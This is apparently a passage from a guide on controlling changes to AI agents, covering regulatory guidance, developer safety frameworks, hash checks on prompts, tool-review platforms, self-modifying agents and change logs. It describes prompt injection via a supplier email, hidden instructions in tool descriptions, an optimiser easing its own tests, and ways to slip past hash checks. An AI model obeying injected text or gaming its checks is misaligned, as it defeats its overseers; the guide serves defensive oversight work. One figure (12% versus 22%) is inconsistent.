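American bank regulators publish guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from a faulty or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), dated 17 April 2026, replaced 2011 guidance that many banks had built their procedures around. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the same text in its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

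The new guidance does not cover generative AI or agents. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the explanation that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Read literally, the guidance would no longer apply to a credit decision if a bank replaced its conventional scoring model with an agent, even though the agent is harder to test.

Regulators can still take action over a bank's use of agents. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is less binding than the EU's rules. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) explains that supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but will do so when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. Either could involve an agent. The regulators have also said that they will ask for public comments on generative and agentic AI, a request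 that CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described as planned on 9 July 2026. For now, a bank in the United States has to decide for itself when a changed agent needs a new review. Narayanan and Nagaraj's proposal to suspend any agent whose model changes is one strict option.

### The AI developers' safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Each framework describes how the company will test for these abilities and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. A developer can't run the most thorough tests on every small update, so it needs a rule for when to repeat them.

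The earliest frameworks tied new tests to set increases in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. A new method that gets the same result from half the computing power counts as a doubling. In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised new tests at every doubling. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

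Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one the company had fully assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in the dangerous fields, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Under the six-month rule, small updates between major releases would eventually trigger a full assessment even if none did so alone, though this could take up to six months. The company official in charge of the policy could also order an assessment at any time.

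In February 2026, Anthropic reorganised the policy around risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain how that model changes the analysis. The timing of reviews now depends mostly on the calendar, so outsiders can easily check it, and Anthropic would find it hard to avoid a review by calling an update small.

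OpenAI's framework of April 2025 dropped the doubling rule and listed the cases it covers instead:

- every frontier model (one of the company's most advanced) that it plans to release to the public;
- any agent that goes well beyond what existing systems can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if this makes the earlier safety reports out of date;
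- an incremental update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

The third of these comes closest to treating an agent as a combination of parts, because it can apply even when the model stays the same. The fourth covers updates between major releases, but only if someone notices the unexpected improvement, so OpenAI has to run some cheaper tests on ordinary updates to find out which ones need the expensive tests.

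Google DeepMind also dropped its fixed multiple in its February 2025 version. The company said it would test its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability. Each test has an alert threshold, set low enough to give a warning before a model reaches the dangerous level, even allowing for progress before the next round of tests. Outsiders have less to check because "regularly" is vaguer than the earlier "every three months".

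All three companies have rewritten their frameworks at least once and may do so again, so a customer who relies on a particular promise should save a dated copy.

These promises were voluntary at first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define how large a modification has to be. Each developer's framework has to explain how the company decides, so two developers could treat the same update differently.

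For someone who runs an ordinary business agent, the main limitation of these tests is that they look for gains in dangerous abilities, while many harmful updates only make a model less reliable. GPT-4o's sycophantic update probably wouldn't have counted as a major gain of this kind. OpenAI deals with such faults through a separate promise to consider a model's behaviour at every launch. The three changes that made Claude Code worse reduced its abilities without altering the model. If a new model made the purchasing agent skip its register check more often, no framework would require the model's developer to investigate.

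### How the four systems compare

The table treats the EU's and the American rules as they stand, leaving out the EBA's draft.

| System | Who classifies a change | What they measure | Can someone approve a change in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider; national authorities can disagree later | Effect on compliance, and any new purpose | Yes, but for most listed uses the provider approves its own plan |
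| FDA plan | The manufacturer, using the plan the FDA authorised | Whether the change is on the list and meets its targets | Yes, the FDA does |
| EU credit-risk models | The bank; the supervisor can overrule it before a notified change starts | Fall in risk-weighted assets, plus lists of design changes | No, except that minor changes need only notice |
| Developers' frameworks | The developer | Growth in dangerous abilities, or time since the last tests | Nobody outside has to approve; small updates go ahead under the existing assessment |

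In all four systems, the organisation that wants the change classifies it first. This creates the same conflict of interest that leads an engineer to call a risky change a patch, and the systems differ mostly in how well they control it. The bank rules control it best, because a bank has to calculate a percentage that its supervisor can recalculate, and the supervisor has two months to object to changes in the middle class. Under the AI Act, the provider decides whether a change "may affect" compliance, and two honest providers could easily disagree about that.

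A numerical threshold also has drawbacks. Risk-weighted assets work for banks because the supervisor's main worry is too little capital, which is measured as a number. No single figure covers the purchasing agent's risks in the same way. Its pass rate would not show that a register check had been removed, and the value of its orders would not show that a purchase had been split. That leaves a company with something more like the banks' combination of a threshold for gradual losses and a list of changes that always need permission.

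Of the four systems, only the FDA's has an outside body review the planned changes and the tests in advance. This takes work, and it suits products that change in predictable ways. It also makes clear what a manufacturer must do if it finds that its software can do something new, such as the 15-minute prediction. The developers' frameworks are the most similar in this respect, since a jump in ability also triggers new tests. Under the AI Act, a new ability requires a new assessment only if it changes the system's purpose or may affect its compliance.

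### Which rules reach the purchasing agent

None of the four would require the company to get its purchasing agent approved again. The FDA's rules wouldn't apply even if the buyer were a hospital, because ordering syringes is not diagnosis or treatment. The bank rules cover models that calculate capital, so they wouldn't apply to the agent even if the company were a bank. At an American bank, the guidance on model risk would explicitly exclude it. The developers' frameworks cover the model inside the agent, which benefits the company indirectly, but they don't assess how well the model makes purchases.

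The AI Act is the law most likely to apply after a change. Article 2, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that puts a system into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based. A British company that built the agent itself and used it at a French branch would count as its provider. Buying from approved companies is not one of the listed high-risk uses, so the company could currently change the agent's model every week without a conformity assessment.

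But the agent could move into the high-risk category without any new software. The listed uses include evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, and a sole trader is an individual. If the company told the agent to pay small suppliers in advance only after checking whether they were likely to go bankrupt, the agent could be scoring people's credit. The employment category includes access to self-employment, so an agent that chose between freelance translators might be selecting workers.

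Either change could take one sentence in the system prompt. The harness, the model and the £50,000 limit would stay the same, and under an interface rule the change would be a minor version. But from 2 December 2027, the company might need a full conformity assessment before releasing it. Whoever labels each release should therefore ask whether the agent now makes decisions about individual people, and the mandate record should state whether the owner allows this.

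## Keeping unapproved changes out of a running agent

The budget holder approved the purchasing agent based on a manifest and test results, but the company's servers may run a different version without anyone intending it. For example, an engineer may fix a prompt directly on the server, or a deployment may fail halfway and leave new settings with old code. Approval routes only work if the software blocks any version that hasn't been through them.

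### Tying an approval to exact contents

A company can enforce this with the hashes in its release manifest:

1. When the owner approves a version, a release tool stores the hash of every prompt, skill, tool definition and code package together with the approval.
2. Before each task, the harness computes the hashes again from what it has loaded.
3. If every hash matches, the task starts. If one doesn't, the harness raises an alert or suspends the agent.

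Some tools have kept honouring an approval after the approved item changed, so an approval should refer to the item's hash, not just its name.

Narayanan and Nagaraj would run this check on the system prompt at every call. Their rule that only validated agents may run also blocks unregistered agents, which the check would miss because they have no stored hash to compare against.

The hash should cover the text the model is about to read. When code upstream of Grok's bot added eleven lines to its instructions in July 2025, a hash of the prompt file alone could have stayed the same. Prompts often contain details that change, such as today's date, so the team should hash the fixed text and let the harness fill in only a short list of fields. An altered harness might skip a check of its own code, so the system that starts the harness has to run that check.

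Anyone who can edit both the prompt and the stored hash can get past the check. The people who write prompts should therefore have no access to the stored hashes.

Suspension isn't always necessary. If the purchasing agent's prompt doesn't match, the harness can reload the approved copy, carry on and alert the team.

Customers can't check a hosted model's hash, so Narayanan and Nagaraj's system regularly queries the provider's service to find out which version is running. It also monitors the agent's written reasoning by converting each run into a list of numbers and comparing the average of the latest 100 runs with the average of 500 approved runs. The threshold for the riskiest agents allows a false alarm in 5% of checks, or two or three a year if the checks are weekly, so a result just over the threshold only triggers a human review. The system suspends the agent if a result is more than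 one and a half times the threshold, or if a smaller alarm goes unresolved for too long.

Splitting the 500 approved runs into two halves and measuring how far apart their averages are gives a threshold that is too low. The real comparison is between the average of all 500 approved runs and the average of 100 other runs, and an average of 100 runs varies more than an average of 250. The variation is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in the real comparison, but only 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 between the two halves. In the simulation, the threshold from the halves flagged unchanged agents about 90% of the time.

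### Two edits to Grok that skipped review

In February 2025, users of X found a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI let anyone read its prompts.

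Publishing the prompts probably shortened the episode because outsiders could check them, but a second employee should have done that before release. Most companies' prompts have no outside readers, so nobody outside the company would spot a bad line in the purchasing agent's prompt.

The second edit went live at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok's reply bot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or a streaming service's name changes. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said the change had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the review process.

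xAI then announced that it would publish its prompts on GitHub, which also gives outsiders a record of each edit. It promised extra checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without a review, and a team working around the clock to catch bad answers that automated systems miss.

The extra checks address the cause most directly. By May, xAI had a review process, but the bot would still run a prompt that had skipped it. Comparing hashes at run time would have stopped both edits, provided that the person making them couldn't also register a new hash. It might not have stopped the July update, which went out through an ordinary release, because a matching hash only proves that the text is the one someone approved.

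### ChatGPT's reviewed snapshots

An agent also depends on tools that other companies run, and some platforms review those tools for their users. OpenAI reviews each plugin (formerly called an app) before ChatGPT's users can find it in the directory. A plugin can contain skills, a connection to the developer's own MCP server, or both. If it connects to a server, the developer must supply five test requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should not.

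Until recently, approval froze what the model could read about the tools. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Submit plugins* described the published tool information and skills as reviewed snapshots. To change them, a developer had to have OpenAI rescan the server, submit a new version, wait for the review and then publish. An earlier guideline, quoted in *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, called tool names, signatures (the inputs a tool accepts) and descriptions "locked for safety".

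In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez describes editing one tool description after approval and finding that ChatGPT kept using the old one. Reconnecting and reinstalling the plugin made no difference. The lock worked as intended here, and it protects users from a publisher who gets approval for a modest description and then rewrites it to steer the model.

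However, the snapshot doesn't include the program behind the description. In the forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a developer worried that upgrading the server before approval would put the new version live. The reply confirmed that OpenAI locked the list of tools at submission while "all actual tool calls still make their way to your live server". The snapshot, like a hash of a closed tool's description, can therefore stay the same when the program changes.

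The thread also shows that enforcement can break. A bug in OpenAI's software released some apps' interface files before their new versions had approval.

### Complaints about delay

Developers objected mainly to the wait. In *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, one developer with a live app had been waiting almost two months to release a small interface fix. Another reported that a first review took about two and a half months and ended in a mistaken rejection, which OpenAI reversed on appeal. A third did not publish an approved app because it had a bug, and expected to wait another three months for the fixed version.

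These complaints come from people annoyed enough to post, so they aren't evidence of the typical wait. They do show how delays in re-approval can make a product worse. One developer was reluctant to work on small improvements if each might take 90 days to approve.

An OpenAI employee apologised in the thread. The company had been rebuilding its systems to handle the volume of submissions, and had deliberately slowed publication to lower the risk of a faulty release. The employee said publication should now be much faster and asked developers to report any wait of more than a week.

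OpenAI also cut the number of repeat reviews. Its *Widget updates no longer require an update submission* let developers change widgets, the small panels an app displays in a chat, without a new review. Its *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* announced that an app approved to embed outside web pages would no longer go back through the sensitive review for that reason alone. Developers replied that rejection emails were still too vague. One, rejected for the fourth time, had to guess which tool had caused the rejection.

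### Automated checks in place of resubmission

By November 2026, OpenAI had dropped the rule that every edited tool description needs a new submission. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the company now scans each published server daily, and changes go live once they pass automated checks. In an example from its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, a developer adds a tool for creating notes, gives the search tool a new option and deletes an archive tool. The next scan removes the archive tool at once. If the new tool passes but the search update doesn't, users get the new tool and keep the old search description.

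An unfinished check doesn't count as a pass. New skills and listing details need a new package and a review, and a server at a different host name needs a new plugin. Fixes to the server go live as soon as the developer deploys them, because OpenAI keeps "the definition, not a copy of your server implementation".

This is a clear improvement for most publishers, since a corrected description no longer waits behind hundreds of others. But buyers have less protection than before, because no one has to read the new text. Automated checks may catch malicious wording, but they can't tell whether a new tool fits the limits a particular company has set for its agent.

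Anthropic's directory has looser rules for tools, letting the publisher of a listed server add, change or remove them by deploying the change, with no new submission. Only edits to the listing need a reviewer, so a server can stay listed after all its original tools are gone. But updates to a plugin's files go through the same security scan as the first submission, and the last published version stays available until a new one passes.

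### Permissions and tools in Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365 handles an agent's permissions separately from its tools. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft (2025) announced a page that lists every permission an agent needs and the risk level of each. A Global Admin, who has full control of a company's account, must consent before an AI Admin, who has less authority, can deploy the agent. Microsoft also planned to automate the process for low-risk agents.

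The notice covers the first consent but not what happens when a later version requests more permissions. Logically, the added permissions should require a new consent, but a company should confirm this before relying on it.

Microsoft usually requires a publisher to resubmit its agent after adding or removing a tool, renaming an input or refining a description. Microsoft then validates the agent again before users see the change, which takes days to weeks. Under a newer method, which is reaching Microsoft's own agents first, Copilot fetches the current list of tools while the agent is running and compares it with the last known list. Classifiers then screen each new or altered tool for harmful content and hidden instructions, and block those that fail.

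Administrators can see on an agent's details page that its tools may change, but they cannot turn this feature off separately. A company that wants to approve every tool itself therefore has to block the whole agent.

None of these platforms can take over the budget holder's decision. A company that builds its own harness can compare every component with the approved manifest, including those that suppliers run. For the purchasing agent, the checks might look like this:

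| What may differ from the approved version | How the company notices | Response |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt or skill | Hash before each task | Reload the approved copy and alert the team |
| Description of a supplier's tool | Hash of the description fetched from the supplier | Switch the tool off until a reviewer has read the new text |
| Supplier's service behind the same description | Daily request for a quote on a known item | Switch the tool off if the price or quantity looks wrong |
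| Model | Model name returned with each answer | Let the agent draft orders only |
| Permissions | Daily comparison with the user-account system | Remove the extra permission and tell the owner |

The daily quote can only catch faults that show up in a quote, so it would miss a supplier that had started to pass on order data.

### Agents that change themselves

Some agents save lessons from their work, rewrite their skills or suggest new wording for their own prompts. Song allows an agent to revise its plan during a task, within that task's budget, but requires any edit to its prompt, tool formats or choice of tools to go through the ordinary release process.

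Under Song's rule, the component that proposes a change never runs it in production. It submits a candidate containing the failures that prompted the change, the proposed edit, the rules the edit affects, test cases and a way to undo it. The separation is useful because the agent reads text from outsiders. If a supplier's email persuaded the purchasing agent that urgent orders don't need a register check, that idea would reach a reviewer as a proposal instead of becoming a standing instruction.

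Song also forbids an automatic optimiser from changing the criteria it has to meet. An optimiser rewarded for a higher pass rate could otherwise raise it by making the tests easier, which is usually less work than improving the agent.

Memory is the weak point in this arrangement because new notes take effect without a release. The company could make the agent save its notes in fixed fields, such as supplier, date and days late. Those fields can't hold instructions, so any new instruction would have to go through review as a proposed edit. The agent would also lose some useful observations that don't fit the fields.

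### A trial of automatic admission tests

The Kicker Research Team's *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) tested a gate for updates to a personal assistant's prompt. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, but here only the prompt could change, not the model or code. The assistant handled simulated email, including messages from attackers who wanted private information or a commitment its owner had not authorised.

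The researchers wrote two deliberately risky edits. In the "autonomy" edit, they encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers and to report briefly that tasks were done. In the "stress" edit, they told it to clear the inbox, share mailbox details on request and stop asking questions.

The procedure runs the current and the proposed instructions on the same cases and repeats any that fail. It undoes parts of the edit to find the cause, then attempts up to two repairs. To be adopted, a version has to meet these conditions:

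- It completes every admission run, of which there are at least five.
- No category of violation appears in more than 10% of the runs, and the worst category is no worse than the current version's worst.
- Its score for usefulness doesn't fall, or its success rate stays within a set tolerance at a lower cost.
- It has no confirmed failure on a case of unauthorised disclosure. Such a failure blocks the update even after a repair.

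If nothing passes, the current instructions stay in use. The table shows how many of 140 attack runs ended in a violation under each set of instructions.

| Model | Original | Autonomy edit | Stress edit | What the gate adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | Neither edit |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 1 | 12 | The autonomy edit |
| Qwen3-14B | 21 | 39 | 55 | Neither edit |

The gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts, twelve because of risk and eight because of usefulness. The attempts were repeated tries at the same two edits on three models, so they cover only six separate cases. The result also doesn't show how the gate would treat ordinary updates. On GPT-5.6 Sol, where the edits did almost no harm, seven of the eight rejections were for usefulness. For the autonomy edit, the scores differed so little that chance could have decided those rejections.

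The results for Qwen3-14B are more convincing, because adopting the stress edit directly would have raised violations from 15% to 39% of runs. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the gate's first search ended before it reached the health case on which the stress edit failed, but the gate's admission runs found the fault.

Repairs had mixed results. All 20 attempts to fix an edit with ready-made clauses failed verification. In a later test, a language model rewrote the stress edit for GPT-5.6 Luna, and violations fell from 9 of 84 runs to none, while safely completed tasks rose from 78 of 87 to all 87. A broad, handwritten rule about authority did exactly as well. On Qwen3-14B, under stronger attacks, a repair developed on a smaller model cut violations from 58 of 84 runs to 15 (18%). That repair did not go through an admission test on Qwen3-14B, and the disclosure rule blocked an attempt to repair the edit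 directly on that model.

The thresholds would be too loose for an agent that spends money. Some decisions were based on only 16 runs, and an agent that completes 16 runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 17%. Comparing only the worst category can also miss new failures. If the current purchasing agent leaves out cost codes in 8% of runs, a new version could start splitting orders in 3% of runs without making the worst category any worse.

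The usefulness score deducts 0.05 whenever the assistant asks its owner for confirmation. If cost and speed are equal, an assistant that always asks and never does harm scores 0.95, while one that never asks and does harm in 4% of runs scores 0.96. The risk conditions are meant to catch the second assistant, but they can miss it in a small test.

Repeated attempts weaken a gate too. If a gate wrongly admits a bad update 5% of the time, a component that can submit four bad versions gets at least one through about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). A company should therefore limit the number of attempts and show the reviewer all of them.

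*Safe Personal RSI* also tested whether deleted memories stay deleted, which matters for rollbacks. The researchers deleted a travel itinerary from the assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone. After 11 minutes of inactivity, an entry with the itinerary reappeared, probably because the software had extracted it again from the stored messages and conversation. This happened under all four sets of instructions. The test didn't use the software's more thorough method for forgetting a person.

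If the purchasing agent has saved a bad note about splitting orders, deleting the note may not be enough. The team also has to remove the conversation it came from, or stop the agent from reading that conversation again, and then check a few days later that the agent hasn't saved the note again.

Another test gave the assistant read-only access to an email account and had it try to write a draft. The assistant's software sent the request anyway, and only the simulated email service rejected it. Approved instructions don't limit what an agent's software can attempt, so the purchasing agent's harness should check each order against the agent's permissions before sending it to a supplier.

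## Writing a change log that records reasons and expected effects

The change log is a dated record of what changed in each version, why, and what the team expected to happen. It supplements hash checks, which can show that the purchasing agent is running version 1.1.0 but not why the team made that version.

### What an entry contains

| Field | What to write | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The line of the release manifest that changed | Software |
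| Exact difference | The old and new text or value | Software |
| Reason | The problem, with some sign that it exists | The author |
| Expected effect | A measure, its present value, the predicted value and a date for checking | The author, before testing |
| Evidence | The tests, the number of runs, the verdict, and what the tests left out | Software and the author |
| Class | The version number, and the risk label with the version it refers to | The reviewer |
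| Approver | A name and a date | The approval system |
| How to undo it | The manifest to return to, and what a rollback would leave behind | The author |
| Observed effect | The results on the checking date | The author, in a later entry |

Software can fill in several of these fields by comparing two manifests. It should print the whole new prompt as well as the changed lines, because an edit can contradict unchanged text. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which a developer reduced the size of the code chunks requested in a prompt from 400 lines to 150, but left a request for the next 400 in the last line. Summarizing the edit as "smaller chunks" would have been accurate but would have hidden the mistake.

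The reason and the expected effect take the most thought to write. They let a reviewer compare the prediction with the evidence and check whether anyone tested the right thing. If the agent behaves oddly months later, they also let someone reading the log tell intended effects from side effects.

A useful prediction includes a number that could turn out wrong. It should also cover what the author expects to stay the same, since side effects appear there. The author should write it before seeing any test results, and nobody should edit it afterwards. If it proves wrong, the correction goes in a new entry.

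Choosing which effect to measure is harder than it looks. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, it might reasonably have predicted that most users would stay on the new setting. That prediction would have been correct, but users complained anyway. A prediction about the number of complaints would have been more informative.

People are unlikely to fill in nine fields carefully for a corrected typo. For a change that small, "spelling; no change in behaviour expected" is enough for both the reason and the prediction, and software can fill in the other fields.

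### How developers document prompt changes

Most developers write much less than this. Tafreshipour and colleagues collected 1,262 prompt changes from 243 open-source projects. Developers made these changes in 931 commits, which are saved sets of file changes with a short message from the author. Only 204 of the messages (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts". The other 62 messages, about one commit in 15, gave some detail about what changed or why. One of the better ones was "Add explanation of when to use SUM vs. COUNT."

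The figure probably makes developers look slightly worse than they were. Many of the commits also added a feature, and the author may have described the feature and treated the new prompt as part of it. A language model sorted the messages, so some will be in the wrong group. All the commits date from before August 2024, and habits may have improved since.

Detailed messages didn't guarantee the intended result either. The researchers looked for projects with documented prompt changes that they could run before and after the edit, but only 7 of 101 had suitable tests or example inputs. The edit had its intended effect in four, no visible effect in two, and an unintended effect in one. Seven cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but the lack of suitable tests or inputs in the other 94 projects is itself a result.

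Ordinary code has a milder form of the same problem. *ComBeautify* (Raj, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of five open-source projects in which 44% of commit messages lacked essential information about what had changed or why. One remedy is a fixed format called Conventional Commits, in which each message starts with a type such as "feat" for a new feature or "fix" for a repair. Software can then assemble a change log and raise the version number automatically.

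Developers don't apply the types consistently enough for that use. Raj and colleagues counted the types developers gave to one routine task, updating a project's dependencies. Among five common types, 46,850 commits used "chore", 17,462 used "fix", 5,072 used "build", 731 used "feat" and 131 used "refactor". A tool that turns "feat" into a MINOR release and "fix" into a PATCH would therefore number the same work differently depending on who did it.

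Raj and colleagues built a tool that rewrites untidy messages in this format, using a language model's summary of the changed files. In their first example, a developer had explained that he removed an item from a build file because the software now copied it straight from another directory. The tool's version, "chore: remove httpd.exp from DISTCLEAN_TARGETS", is much tidier but omits the reason. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the tool writes only the opening line and leaves the optional body to people. Still, a team that lets a model write its log from the differences alone will get a good account of what changed but only a guess at why.

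### Four motives for a change

More recently, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, gathered 84,200 agent skills and about 750,000 related commits from GitHub. They studied the motives behind changes to the 5,628 most actively edited skills, using four categories adapted from older research on software maintenance. The table applies these categories to the purchasing agent and gives the kind of prediction that suits each.

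| Motive | Meaning | Example | Prediction to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Repair something that doesn't work as designed | The agent orders 10 boxes when asked for 10 units | This mistake stops |
| Adaptive | Keep up with an outside change | The supplier register gets a new record format | Results stay the same |
| Perfective | Improve something that already works | The agent asks fewer questions | One measure improves by a stated amount |
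| Preventive | Reduce a future risk | The harness rejects unlisted delivery addresses | Normal orders don't change, and a test order to a false address fails |

Perfective changes, which are improvements rather than fixes, made up 50.4% of the total. This matters for the log because a corrective change has an obvious test, while an improvement can't be tested until someone chooses a measure.

Because developers don't record their motives in any standard place, Huang and colleagues inferred them from messages, edited lines and the surrounding text. A language model did most of the labelling and agreed with human labels 84% of the time, so the shares are approximate.

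They also tested whether 876 commits meant to improve security had done so, by running two security scanners on each skill before and after the change. With Cisco's scanner, the number of serious risks fell in 15.2% of cases, stayed the same in 72.3% and rose in 12.5%. With Snyk's, it fell in 10.8% and rose in 7.3%. Scanners can overlook a real improvement, such as an instruction to ask before deleting files, so many of these edits may have helped. But a log entry reading "improved security" is not evidence that security improved.

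### What Claude Code's change log recorded

Public logs show how well-staffed companies record changes. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code often covers several releases a week, some with dozens of items. The table compares it with Anthropic's later disclosures about the changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026.

| Date | What Anthropic did | What the change log recorded |
|---|---|---|
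| 4 March | Lowered the default reasoning effort to medium | The new default, a general reason and how to change it |
| 26 March | Began clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | Nothing |
| 7 April | Raised the default to high again | The old and new values, without a reason |
| 10 April | Fixed the bug in the clearing | Nothing, in a list of 46 items |
| 16 April | Limited the length of the model's text | Nothing |

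The reason given in the March entry was that medium effort is "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". Anthropic could have given a more useful reason, because its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort. If the entry had included those two results, users who noticed a decline would have known where to look for the cause.

The clearing of old reasoning is the kind of change people leave out of a log because they expect nobody to notice it. That expectation is a prediction, so it is worth recording. With an entry such as "sessions idle for an hour will resume at lower cost, with no other difference", users could have compared the date of the change with the start of the forgetfulness. The entry might not have sped up the repair much, since Anthropic's engineers could see their own code changes and still needed more than a week to confirm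 the cause.

Even the reversal is hard to follow. Anthropic's later account gives 7 April as the date for everyone, but the entry for that day covers only API-key, cloud-platform, Team, and Enterprise users. Anthropic listed the same change for Pro and Max subscribers in a weekly digest in late April. A Max subscriber who read only the later account could easily misattribute a bad result from mid-April.

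The same log contains a good follow-up entry, which gives the earlier version, the intended effect and the side effect in one line. On 15 April, Anthropic limited how often Claude Code retried a failed request, because the retries could leave people waiting for minutes. It withdrew the limit the next day, explaining that "it traded long waits for more outright failures during API overload".

Anthropic has kept the log going until at least 10 November 2026, and by then it included some changes to what the model reads. On 4 November, Anthropic (2026) recorded removing a fix that preserved the model's earlier reasoning in certain resumed conversations, and warned that this reasoning "can now be dropped". This is close to the change it left out of the log in March. Another autumn entry describes new instructions for what Claude should do when a safeguard stops one of its helper agents. Few entries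 include a reason, and hardly any include a figure that a reader could check. In April, Anthropic also opened an account on X to explain product decisions at more length, which helps, but those explanations are harder to match to a version.

### Published prompts and release notes

Anthropic also publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, though not those of Claude Code. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German edition of one of these pages, gives the date 1 September 2026 and then the exact text of the prompt, without the reasons for its wording.

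The next day, the programmer Simon Willison compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). He found a long new section forbidding Claude to reproduce lyrics and linked it to a lawsuit by two music publishers that had become news days earlier. The link is plausible, but only Anthropic knows the reason for the change. He also noticed that a rule about ending abusive conversations was gone. When he asked the model, it still described such a rule and attributed it to extra instructions that the software adds for particular features. A model's account of its own instructions isn't fully reliable, but this one would explain why the rule still seemed to apply. Anyone who read only the published text would have concluded that Anthropic had dropped it.

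Willison now has software that stores each prompt, marks the differences and has an OpenAI model summarise them. He chose OpenAI's model partly because Claude's own prompt might bias its summary. The service is good, and Anthropic could improve on it by explaining each change in one sentence.

OpenAI took a different position on its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which turned out to be sycophantic. The Decoder reported at the time that the company had described its aims, such as better timing in saving memories and conversations that led to more "productive results", but had published no detailed change log. OpenAI said the field lacked research methods for tracking and communicating subtle improvements at scale, and called model updates an "artisanal, multi-person effort".

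Nobody can list every effect of further training, but OpenAI did know what it had put into the update, including a new reward signal based on users' ratings. A log could have listed that signal and what the company hoped it would do.

xAI chose GitHub for publishing Grok's prompts, and GitHub stores every edit with its date and exact difference. It doesn't require a meaningful reason, so whether readers get one depends on the person making the edit.

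| Log | Exact text | Reasons | Expected effects | How current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's change log | Rarely | Sometimes | Seldom, and without figures | Entries up to at least 10 November 2026 |
| Prompts of the Claude apps | Yes, for the core prompt | No | No | New prompt published with Fable 5.1 in September 2026 |
| OpenAI's notes on the April 2025 GPT-4o update | No | Few | General aims | Announced at release; OpenAI later promised fuller notes |
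| xAI's prompt repository | Yes, for published prompts | Up to whoever makes the edit | Up to whoever makes the edit | In use in mid-2025; less certain since |

None of the four would be enough for the owner of an agent that spends money, but they are written for the public, and each company presumably keeps fuller internal records.

### A bad entry and a good one

Suppose the purchasing agent often asks people when they need their goods, and waits a day or more for the answer. The team adds a line to the system prompt, and someone logs it like this:

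> 1.1.0: Improved the prompt. The agent is more efficient and asks fewer unnecessary questions.

No one can check this, because it doesn't identify the questions or how many fewer there should be. Here is a fuller entry for the same change, with invented figures:

| Field | Version 1.1.0, released 1 March |
|---|---|
| Component | System prompt |
| Exact difference | Added: "If a request has no delivery date, order standard delivery. Do not ask the requester." |
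| Reason | In the last 1,000 requests, the agent asked for a delivery date 120 times and waited 30 hours on average for a reply. Nearly all the replies were "any time". |
| Expected effect by 12 April | Questions about delivery dates fall from 12% of requests to under 2%. The average wait falls from 6.6 hours to under 4. Other questions stay at about 10% of requests, and wrong quantities at about 1%. |
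| Evidence | 460 test requests taken from completed orders. Version 1.0.0 passed 423 and version 1.1.0 passed 419. Verdict "not worse", with a margin of five points. |
| Class | MINOR; low risk compared with 1.0.0 |
| Approver | R. Osei, who did not write the change, 26 February |
| How to undo it | Redeploy manifest 1.0.0, last run successfully on 25 February. Check the memory notes that 1.1.0 wrote. Orders already placed will stand. |
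| Observed effect | Due 12 April |

The agent asked a question on 22% of requests and waited 30 hours each time, which averages 6.6 hours over all requests. If it asks on 12% of requests and each wait is still 30 hours, the predicted average is 3.6 hours.

One prediction in this entry is that the agent will keep asking its other questions, such as whether "10" means boxes or units. But the test requests came from completed orders, in which somebody had already settled the quantity, so no test could have shown whether the agent still asked about an unclear one. A careful reviewer could have noticed this gap, but the reviewer in this example missed it.

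### The follow-up entry

Six weeks later, the agent has handled 230 requests, and the author adds a new entry:

| Prediction for 1.1.0 | Observed by 12 April | Result |
|---|---|---|
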